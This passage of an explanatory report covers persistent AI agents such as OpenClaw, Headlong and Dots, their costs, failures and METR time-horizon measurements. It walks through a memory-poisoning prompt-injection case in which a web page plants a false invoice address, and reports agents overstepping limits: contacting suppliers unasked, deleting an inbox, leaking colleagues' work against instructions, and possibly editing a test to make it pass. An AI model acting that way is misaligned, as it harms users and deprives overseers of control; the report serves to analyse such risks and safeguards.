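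An outbox, the counterpart to the inbox, stores each outgoing message until the software has confirmed delivery. If the worker sends the question to the supplier but crashes before recording that it did, it sends the question again after restarting. Photon, a software company, recommends giving each message an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so the receiving service can discard the copy. Failing to deliver a finished job's result is at least as bad as sending a message twice. OpenClaw deletes a one-off job only after confirming delivery, unless the job didn't require delivery.

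An agent can do the wrong thing even when all this machinery works perfectly. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a November 2026 article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, lists one such problem in a section titled "Durable is not the same as correct": the world changes while an agent waits. If a manager approves an order on Friday and the agent places it on Monday, the price may have doubled in between. The agent still has the saved approval, but the manager gave it for the old price.

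### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, made persistent agents popular outside companies and laboratories. *The Lobster in the Machine*, from the UN University Campus Computing Centre, dates the first version, called Clawdbot, to November 2025. It was later renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw. At one point it gained 60,000 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of developers' interest) in 72 hours. People install it on their own computer, choose which company's model it runs, and talk to it through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack.

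A single program, the gateway, stays running all the time. *Core Concepts*, an unofficial guide, explains that it owns the sessions, the agent loop, the tools, the schedule and the connections to chat apps. The agent's identity and memory are in a folder of plain text files:

| File | Contents | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions | Start of each session |
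| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and limits | Start of each session |
| USER.md | Facts about the user | Start of each session |
| MEMORY.md | Selected long-term memories | Start of each session |
| Daily notes | What happened on each date | Only when the model searches for it |

A nightly dreaming process moves lasting facts into MEMORY.md. The user can correct any of these files. An OpenClaw agent can edit them too, so it can rewrite its own personality or rules.

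The files guide the model but can't enforce rules. *Core Concepts* gives the example of a SOUL.md line that forbids purchases without approval. The model will usually follow it, but only the approval settings in the gateway can enforce it. By default, those settings let the agent run commands without asking, and the commands run directly on the user's computer rather than in a sandbox.

OpenClaw's best-known feature is the heartbeat. Every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic account, the gateway starts a turn in the agent's main session and has the model check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the model replies with a fixed code and the user sees no message. These scheduled turns can make OpenClaw seem to have ideas of its own. The Agent Stack points out that when the agent seems to think of something at 3 a.m., a timer or an outside event has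 usually started an ordinary turn.

### What 48 wake-ups a day cost

A 30-minute heartbeat wakes the agent 48 times a day, and each wake-up sends its context to the model at least once. The cost of the input is:

daily cost = n · k · C · p / 1,000,000

Here n is the number of wake-ups, k the number of model runs per wake-up, C the context in tokens, and p the price per million input tokens. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a heartbeat includes the full context of the main session, so C can be large. A scheduled job can start in a fresh session instead.

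Suppose each wake-up runs the model once and finds nothing to do. At GPT-6 Astra's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $1 for reused input, the bill is:

| Context at each wake-up | Input per day | Cost per day | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 4.8 million | $48.00 | $1,440 |
| 100,000 tokens, all reused | 4.8 million | $4.80 | $144 |
| 10,000 tokens, fresh session | 0.48 million | $4.80 | $144 |

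So an agent with a long conversation history could spend over $1,400 a month on checks that find nothing new. The second row is optimistic because it assumes the provider keeps the stored computation for the half hour between wake-ups. Checking an inbox also takes a tool call, and the model then has to run again to read the result. A cheaper model would lower the cost in every row, and OpenClaw can restrict heartbeats to certain hours or give them less context. But with less context, the model may not recognize that an email is important if the conversation that made it important is missing.

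Waking an agent less often saves money but delays its responses. With a 30-minute interval, an urgent email waits 15 minutes on average. Plant, an OpenClaw user, set the heartbeat to 10 minutes and still objected to the gap between checks, during which the agent notices nothing new. Each check also used computation, even when it found nothing. Events avoid this trade-off where they are available. If the mail service reports each new message, the agent can sleep until one comes.

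### Agents that keep thinking

A heartbeat leaves the agent idle most of the day. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) describes a harness, built with MIT and released in August, that removes the idle time. The harness repeatedly prompts the model to choose its next thought given its past thoughts. A thought can continue a monologue or trigger an action. Messages from people enter the stream of thoughts as observations, and the model decides whether and when to answer.

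Headlong's mechanism is closer to OpenClaw's than the description suggests. Both make a series of separate model calls. Each Headlong run schedules the next one when it ends, and that entry in the record wakes the loop again. Unlike in OpenClaw, the agent's own last thought is enough to prompt the next call.

Laude's staff share one Headlong agent, called Audel, which they reach through Slack, Telegram and a phone app. Audel has reviewed two colleagues' unfinished code without being asked and found a hard-coded model name. On its first day, it sent a colleague an audit of eight abandoned code branches, then corrected its count ten minutes later. Because Audel has a single stream of thought, it can connect what different people are doing, but it also often tells one person what another is working on, even though the staff have asked it not to. Laude describes Headlong as alpha research software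 and advises users to run it in a sandbox, with a spending limit on the account that pays for the model.

OpenAI seemed to be working on something between the two. According to Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*, Wired found code in August 2026 for a "Persistent mode" in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The mode would keep Codex working until the user put it to sleep. A related feature, "Proactivity", seemed to let Codex create follow-up tasks for itself. OpenAI didn't answer Gizmodo's questions, and unreleased code often changes, so this is evidence only of an experiment.

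### Products released in 2026

OpenAI did release always-on agents, called Dots, the next month, in ChatGPT rather than Codex. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that the rollout began on 29 September for subscribers to two of the more expensive plans. Each Dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own computer in the cloud, which the user can open to watch it work. It can access more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, the user's own laptop.

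When a Dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, but its connections to the user's apps are read-only during that time. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. Actions that could affect an account or share information must also pass an automatic review, and a monitoring system can pause the agent.

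Meta had released its own personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. Muse also runs on a dedicated cloud computer, and Meta says most uses are free. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026) counts nine always-on products that companies launched or substantially updated in 2026, including some from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. The products differ in whose identity the agent uses, which actions need approval and how much of the record the customer can inspect. OpenAI is also testing specialist agents, each with its own credentials and a single job, such as processing invoices. Its engineers help each customer define the agent's responsibilities.

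### How they hold up over days and weeks

The success stories are striking, but they are the ones people chose to share, and nobody counted the agents that negotiated badly or earned nothing. The UN University Campus Computing Centre describes an OpenClaw agent that negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while its owner slept. It also describes another, Felix, that earned over $100,000 without daily supervision, though that figure is revenue rather than profit.

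Better evidence comes from people who had to keep such agents running. Every, a media and software company, ran dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent's Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026) reports that the agents needed constant monitoring, their logins kept expiring, and staff had to repair crashes by hand. Conversations also reset daily, and several memory systems overlapped. The company replaced these agents with one shared agent on Anthropic's hosted service. Plant had trouble on a much smaller scale, when a short checklist for email, calendar and tasks led to six kinds of failure that took weeks to sort out.

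Some agents can do part of this upkeep themselves. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes several agents run by researchers at Northeastern University. When a restart removed software the browser needed, the agents worked out what was missing, installed it and wrote a script to prevent a repeat. When their email connection crashed, they logged in again and corrected the settings at 3 a.m. The lab doesn't report how many repairs failed, so these examples don't show how often the agents succeed.

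An agent can't repair anything if its model is unavailable. In October 2026, one operator's account reached its usage limit, and the provider rejected every request. Over nine days, 182 runs failed. The scheduler kept starting runs on time, so checking it would have shown no problem. No alarm went off because the only reports came from the agents, which couldn't write them when their runs failed. An agent discovered the failures in the first run after the limit was lifted. It is more useful to have each run send a confirmation when it finishes, and to have separate software raise an alarm if the confirmation doesn't arrive.

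Even a small error rate produces regular errors at this pace. An agent that wakes 48 times a day completes 1,440 runs in a month. If 99% of them go right, about 14 go wrong, and even at 99.9%, one or two do. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as a missed newsletter, but a harmful one may look the same until somebody checks.

People who deploy agents were cautious about them in early 2026. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe compared OpenClaw to a toddler that needs watching, but thought it reasonable to let such an agent scan messages or follow the news overnight. Another interviewee, Shoham, saw more room for automation in structured fields such as coding, but said that making agents reliable enough for most business processes often takes more work than it saves. These interviews took place in February, before the current models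 were released, so they may be too pessimistic about reliability. Even with more reliable agents, though, somebody still has to define what a good result is for a process that has never been written down.

### Poisoned memory

Prompt injection normally ends with the session, but it can last for months if the agent saves the injected text. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The user's invoices now go to this address", and the agent records it in the daily notes as a fact. The nightly process rates it as important and moves it to MEMORY.md, which the harness loads at the start of every later session. Nothing in the file shows that the sentence came from a stranger's web page, and the model has good reason to trust its own notes.

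Repetition also favours the attacker. If the model acted on the false note in 1% of wake-ups, and the wake-ups were independent, the chance of it acting at least once would be 38% after a day of 48 wake-ups and 97% after a week. Real wake-ups aren't independent, since most have nothing to do with invoices, but the attacker needs to succeed only once and doesn't have to be present when it does.

*Core Concepts* warns that OpenClaw's workspace files are open to this kind of attack because the agent can write to them. Attackers can also use skills, which are folders of instructions that users share on a public site called ClawHub. Some have been malicious. *The Agent Stack* cites research, highlighted by Cisco's security team, that found at least one vulnerability in 26% of 31,000 skills. A vulnerability isn't necessarily an attack, so the share of malicious skills must be much smaller. Still,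 a skill remains in place once installed, and its text goes back into the context whenever the agent uses it.

### Drift and unwanted initiative

An agent can also depart from what the user wanted without an attacker's involvement. Suppose a user asks it to monitor competitors' prices. In the first run, the agent saves a note to write a weekly price report. In a later run, it judges the report too thin and adds suppliers' prices. In the next, it emails two suppliers for quotes. Each step is a reasonable extension of the last note, but the user never wanted it to contact anyone. During a single long task, the original request is usually still in the context or its summary, but across many sessions the model may see only its own latest interpretation of that request.

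Features that let an agent set its own tasks lengthen this chain. Headlong is designed to let an agent set its own tasks, and Laude's staff enjoy the results. It is less clear what would count as drift for an agent that nobody has given a goal.

Initiative that one person welcomes will annoy or harm another. One of the Bau Lab's agents, Mira, emailed everyone in the lab to introduce itself before anyone told it to stop. The UN University Campus Computing Centre reports that one OpenClaw agent filed a rebuttal to an insurance company's refusal without being asked, and that another created a dating profile for its owner and started screening matches. Gizmodo mentions an agent that deleted someone's entire inbox overnight. The unprompted audit of eight branches of code and the unprompted dating profile both come from a design in which the user supplies access and general aims, and the model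 chooses the specific actions. Improving the model's judgement should reduce the bad cases, but it can't supply a preference that the user never expressed.

### Who is responsible

When an agent acts on a direct request, an obvious way to start finding out why is to ask the person who made it. A persistent agent may act because of a timer, a stranger's email and a note from three weeks ago. Tracing those causes requires records, and some designs keep few. OpenClaw creates a task record for each scheduled job but never for a heartbeat, so the session transcript is the main record of what the agent decided during a heartbeat.

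Shared agents make this worse. Laude hasn't studied what Audel does when two people give it conflicting instructions. At the Bau Lab, an agent called Flux was created through a conversation with another agent, Ash, rather than set up by a person. If Flux sent something damaging, the person who ran Ash, the person who paid for the computer, and the lab could each reasonably say they hadn't asked for it. OpenAI's plan to give specialist agents their own credentials would show which agent did what, but a company would still have to name a person responsible for each agent.

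### Safeguards and what they cost

The most reliable protection is to limit access. The Agent Stack recommends running OpenClaw on a dedicated machine, giving it separate accounts with narrow permissions, and starting with tasks that only involve reading or drafting. These limits prevent the agent from deleting its owner's inbox, but they also rule out much of what made OpenClaw attractive, such as negotiating a car price by email, which requires permission to send messages.

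Requiring approval before consequential actions keeps more of the benefit, as the unsent invoice shows, but it takes the user's time and attention. A user whose agent asks ten questions overnight has to answer them all in the morning. Automatic review, as in Dots, spares the user those decisions but adds a second system that can make mistakes. OpenAI still tells users to check important work.

Keeping a separate session for each person prevents the leaks that Audel is prone to. OpenClaw has a setting for this because, by default, private messages from different people can share one context. With separate sessions, though, the agent can no longer notice that two colleagues are solving the same problem.

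For memory, a harness can store the source of every note and keep the user's original request in a file that the agent can't edit. It can then hold notes that come from outside text until a person confirms them, so that they don't affect later sessions before then. Holding these notes would stop the false invoice address, and keeping the original request would help against drift, because the agent could compare its plan with the user's own words in each run. But an agent that can't update its memory freely learns more slowly, and someone has to review the held notes.

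A spending limit protects against runaway loops and is essential for an agent that runs continuously, like Headlong's. But the limit can also cause failures, as it did for the operator with 182 dead runs. The alarm for such failures has to run outside the agent, on a system that doesn't depend on the model.

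## What each part contributes when they are combined

A persistent agent combines a base model, several kinds of post-training, a harness and stored state. Following one job through the whole system makes it easier to see what each part does.

### One failing test

Suppose a company's program reminds customers of their appointments a day ahead. A timer starts the program's tests at 12:30 every night. One Sunday in autumn, the test for tomorrow's reminders fails, although nobody has changed the code since Thursday.

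| What happens | Part at work |
|---|---|
| The testing service reports the failure to the event inbox, and a worker starts a run | Persistence |
| The harness loads the instructions, the error and a saved note: this test also failed one night last autumn, then passed the next day | Memory |
| The model writes out two possible causes, Thursday's change and the date, and plans a way to tell them apart | Chain of thought, strengthened by reinforcement learning |
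| It requests the same test with the clock set to Saturday, then to Monday | Function calling |
| Both tests pass, so it opens the code for working out dates and finds that "tomorrow" means 24 hours from now. The clocks go back today, so the day has 25 hours | The agent loop |
| It changes the code to add one calendar day. A second test then fails, and it corrects the edit | The agent loop, and practice from training inside it |
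| The full set of tests prints a very long log, and the harness removes older results to make room | Context management |
| The model writes a short explanation for the developers and proposes the change, as its instructions require | Preference training |
| The harness blocks any direct change to the live program, saves a note and sends the proposal | Permissions and persistence |

The base model contributes at every step. It supplies the facts that clocks change in autumn and that programmers often get this wrong, and the knowledge of how to write the correction.

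### Taking the parts away

Without persistence, nobody looks at the failure until Monday. By then the day has 24 hours again and the test passes, so the bug stays in the program for another year.

Without a chain of thought, the model would be more likely to act on the first plausible cause and undo Thursday's change. The next night's test would pass, making the wrong diagnosis look correct. The saved note makes this error less likely because it points to the date. Without the note, a good model could still find the cause, but it would have to consider the date unprompted.

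If the model had no tools, it could only guess at the cause. Without function calling, tools would work only when the harness managed to find a command in the model's prose. With a single round of tool use, the model would make the first edit, which breaks another test, and would never receive the error.

A model that had never trained inside a loop might call the right tools but use them badly, as the small Qwen model did in the Codex harness before Polar trained it there. Without context management, the long log could overflow the window and end the run. A careless summary could also omit the instruction to propose changes without applying them.

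A base model with no post-training might respond to the error log by writing more of it. The effect of removing only the preference training is harder to predict, because supervised examples and reinforcement learning also teach a model to carry out a task. The explanation to the developers would probably worsen most.

Removing the permissions would do no harm on this night, because the correction is right, but another time the model might edit a test to make it pass, and the faulty program would go straight to customers.

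The parts can also substitute for one another, so the loss from removing one depends on what remains. A larger window reduces the need for compaction, and a developer who works at night could replace the timer. Measuring a part's contribution therefore requires an experiment that changes only that part.

### METR's time horizon

Comparing systems over several years is difficult because benchmarks become less useful over time. METR instead measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes half the time.

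According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for attempts that cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve of this kind:

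p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the value at which it is 80%.

The horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people in the comparison also start without background on the project, so an employee who knew the code would often be quicker. A thousand one-hour problems don't add up to a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand copies of the agent could solve them separately.

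### From two seconds to a working week

The table combines values from several stages of METR's work. The GPT-2 figure comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and the figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the estimate for Opus 4.6, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the one for Claude Mythos Preview.

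| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 (2025) | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 hours | – |

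METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, and Metavert lists 4.9 hours as the current time horizon for Opus 4.5. The correction hardly changes the overall trend. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about 14 times in seven years.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a doubling time of about seven months and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. It attributed the gains mainly to greater reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, which are the abilities that reasoning models and agent training are meant to improve. The January 2026 version enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228:

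| Period of model releases | Doubling time, original method | Doubling time, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and by a factor of 17 if it doubles every 89 days. The two methods agree exactly for the whole period partly because METR reused its old estimates for models released before 2023. The faster growth since 2023 comes from the new mix of tasks, which lowered the two GPT-4 estimates by 35% and 57% and raised the GPT-5 estimate by 55%.

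Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements again in November 2026 (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

### Uncertainty on long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than a working day to more than a working week. It is this wide because long tasks are scarce, and a model that solves most of them leaves little evidence of where it would begin to fail. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed only five of them under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the others would take people. METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

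*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate would stay about the same, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out.

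A doubling may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the jump between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 may reflect how little difficulty increases over this range.

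### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Success would then halve with every additional horizon's length:

p(t) = 2^(−t / h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. The formula is the same as the one for unrepaired errors, pᴺ, with minutes in place of steps.

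tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's original figures for two models, which allow a rough test:

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

The measured values are about a fifth of the 50% horizon. These agents were either less reliable on short tasks or more reliable on long ones than the model predicts. The test is indirect because both horizons come from the same fitted curve.

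METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failure rate were constant, it would have a 40% to 63% chance of success on each of these tasks, and would pass all six attempts at most 7% of the time. Success evidently depends a lot on the particular task, and length is only a rough guide to difficulty.

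Variation between tasks could also explain the low 80% horizons. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task, but its 50% horizon is 30 minutes for half of the tasks and eight hours for the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 90 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, close to o3's figures. Ord's model may therefore still describe similar tasks reasonably well. The difference matters to an operator because retrying helps with random failures but not with tasks that the agent always fails.

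### Current models without a chain of thought

A model that may not write anything before its answer has to do all its reasoning inside the network. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models under this restriction, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. They enforced it with special prompts and constraints on the output. They tested the models on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, knowledge and tool use, then calculated time horizons by METR's method.

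Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. This three-minute time horizon is roughly what METR measured for GPT-4 in an agent loop, though on different tasks. The horizon without a chain of thought doubled every 373 days, with a wide interval of 167 to 691 days. METR's horizon on software tasks, measured with a chain of thought, has doubled about twice as fast.

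Ward and colleagues also measured a question's difficulty by the number of tokens that an earlier reasoning model, o3-mini, needs to answer it. Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. Newer networks therefore do a fair amount of reasoning internally. The test may underestimate how much, because answering at once is unnatural for a reasoning model.

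The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since then have come from written reasoning. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every 373 days grows about 8-fold, while one that doubles every 131 days, METR's rate since 2023, grows about 330-fold. But besides writing out their reasoning, METR's agents use tools over many rounds, while many of the questions behind the other trend need only a single answer. Some of the difference must therefore come from the agent loop and from training inside it.

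### Changing the harness or the model

METR compared harnesses when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to an open-source system called Inspect. It ran five models on the same tasks in both:

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
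| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Changing the harness altered a model's time horizon by a factor of 1.5 at most, while switching from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 within Inspect raised the horizon by a factor of 45. Only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in one harness than in another. When METR repeated the comparison for three models on its newer tasks, the differences almost disappeared.

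Both of these harnesses were competent, though. A harness that suits the model poorly can reduce performance far more, as Codex did with the small Qwen model. SWE-agent's special commands also made a large difference to GPT-4 Turbo's performance.

The harness also makes the strongest models harder to compare. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter written for OpenAI's models. MindStudio suggests that the adapter preserves the model's reasoning between steps, and points out that OpenAI compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, called the result a step change in interactive reasoning. But because both the model and the test conditions changed, it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the adapter.

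METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested how the choice of model affects what people achieve with it. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the models, but it covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure.

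The best model to put in a harness depends on the task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on a general index from the research group Epoch AI, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software engineering part of the index, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published results on tool use, prompting, scaffolding (an older word for the harness), choosing among several answers and generating training data. For each technique, it estimates how much more training computation would give the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Multiplying these estimates would not reliably give the combined effect,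 because two techniques may fix the same mistakes. The estimates also predate reasoning models, which, unprompted, now do much of what these techniques were meant to add.

### Larger models and more code

A rival explanation is that better base models account for most of the progress. On this view, developers trained larger networks on more text and far more code, and the rest was relatively easy. Two comparisons support this. AutoGPT was less successful than later agents that used much the same loop, and mini-SWE-agent does well with a strong model even though its harness is simple.

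The importance of training on code was clear early on. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI asked models to write short Python functions and ran tests on the results. GPT-3 solved none of the problems. GPT-J, which had about 1/29 as many parameters but more code in its training data, solved 11.4%. Codex, a GPT model of up to 12 billion parameters with further training on public code, solved 28.8%. So for programming, training on more code helped more than using a much larger network. An agent needs to be able to program even for jobs that aren't about software, since it often acts by writing commands.

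The model's size and general quality also matter. Ivison and colleagues trained several Qwen models for terminal work. The largest, which was also a newer version, did better before the training than the smaller ones did after it. Reinforcement learning also needs a base model that sometimes succeeds at the task.

But scale can't explain the improvements that researchers measured with the base model held fixed. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose about fivefold without any change in size, and contractors preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. The tests without a chain of thought also count against the view that better base models explain nearly all of the improvement. If that were true, the horizon without written reasoning should have grown about as fast as the horizon with it.

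The contributions most plausibly multiply. A better base model makes each written step more likely to be right, which helps a long chain or an agent loop at every step. A small improvement in the base model can therefore make a large difference on long tasks. Raising the reliability of each step from 98% to 99% barely changes the result of a one-step task, but it increases success on a 100-step task from 13% to 37%.

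A cleaner test would give GPT-3 today's post-training and run it in a modern harness. METR didn't remeasure GPT-3 for its January 2026 version, partly because this would have required major changes to how the harness handles tool calls. The leading companies also publish little about the size and training data of their current models, so outsiders can't separate the two causes very precisely.

### What whole systems achieve at work

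Benchmarks tend to use tasks that software can check, but many tasks in ordinary work can't be checked this way. The November update from Kinniment and colleagues therefore included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

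OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers the use of AI inside the company. According to Faisal, OpenAI acknowledges the same gap there between work that can be checked and work that requires judgement.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, checks benchmark predictions against data from OpenAI and similar data from Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models in September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the real horizon implied by OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one implied by Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares estimates for the same models. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

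Naam is right that benchmark horizons shouldn't be read as forecasts of ordinary work, but the ratio of 133 overstates the difference in ability. The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction from Epoch AI's index, not a METR measurement. The 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to tasks that an agent can't do, however short they are. If one task in four requires a password or conversation the agent can't access, its success rate can't exceed 75%, so its 80% horizon is zero however capable the model is. Better connections and permissions might then help more than a better model.

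Missing access may be only part of the problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's benchmark index.

One likely reason is that such work has fewer automatic checks. In the reminder example, a second test exposed the agent's faulty first edit. A research report has no such test, so an agent can easily stop at its first draft.
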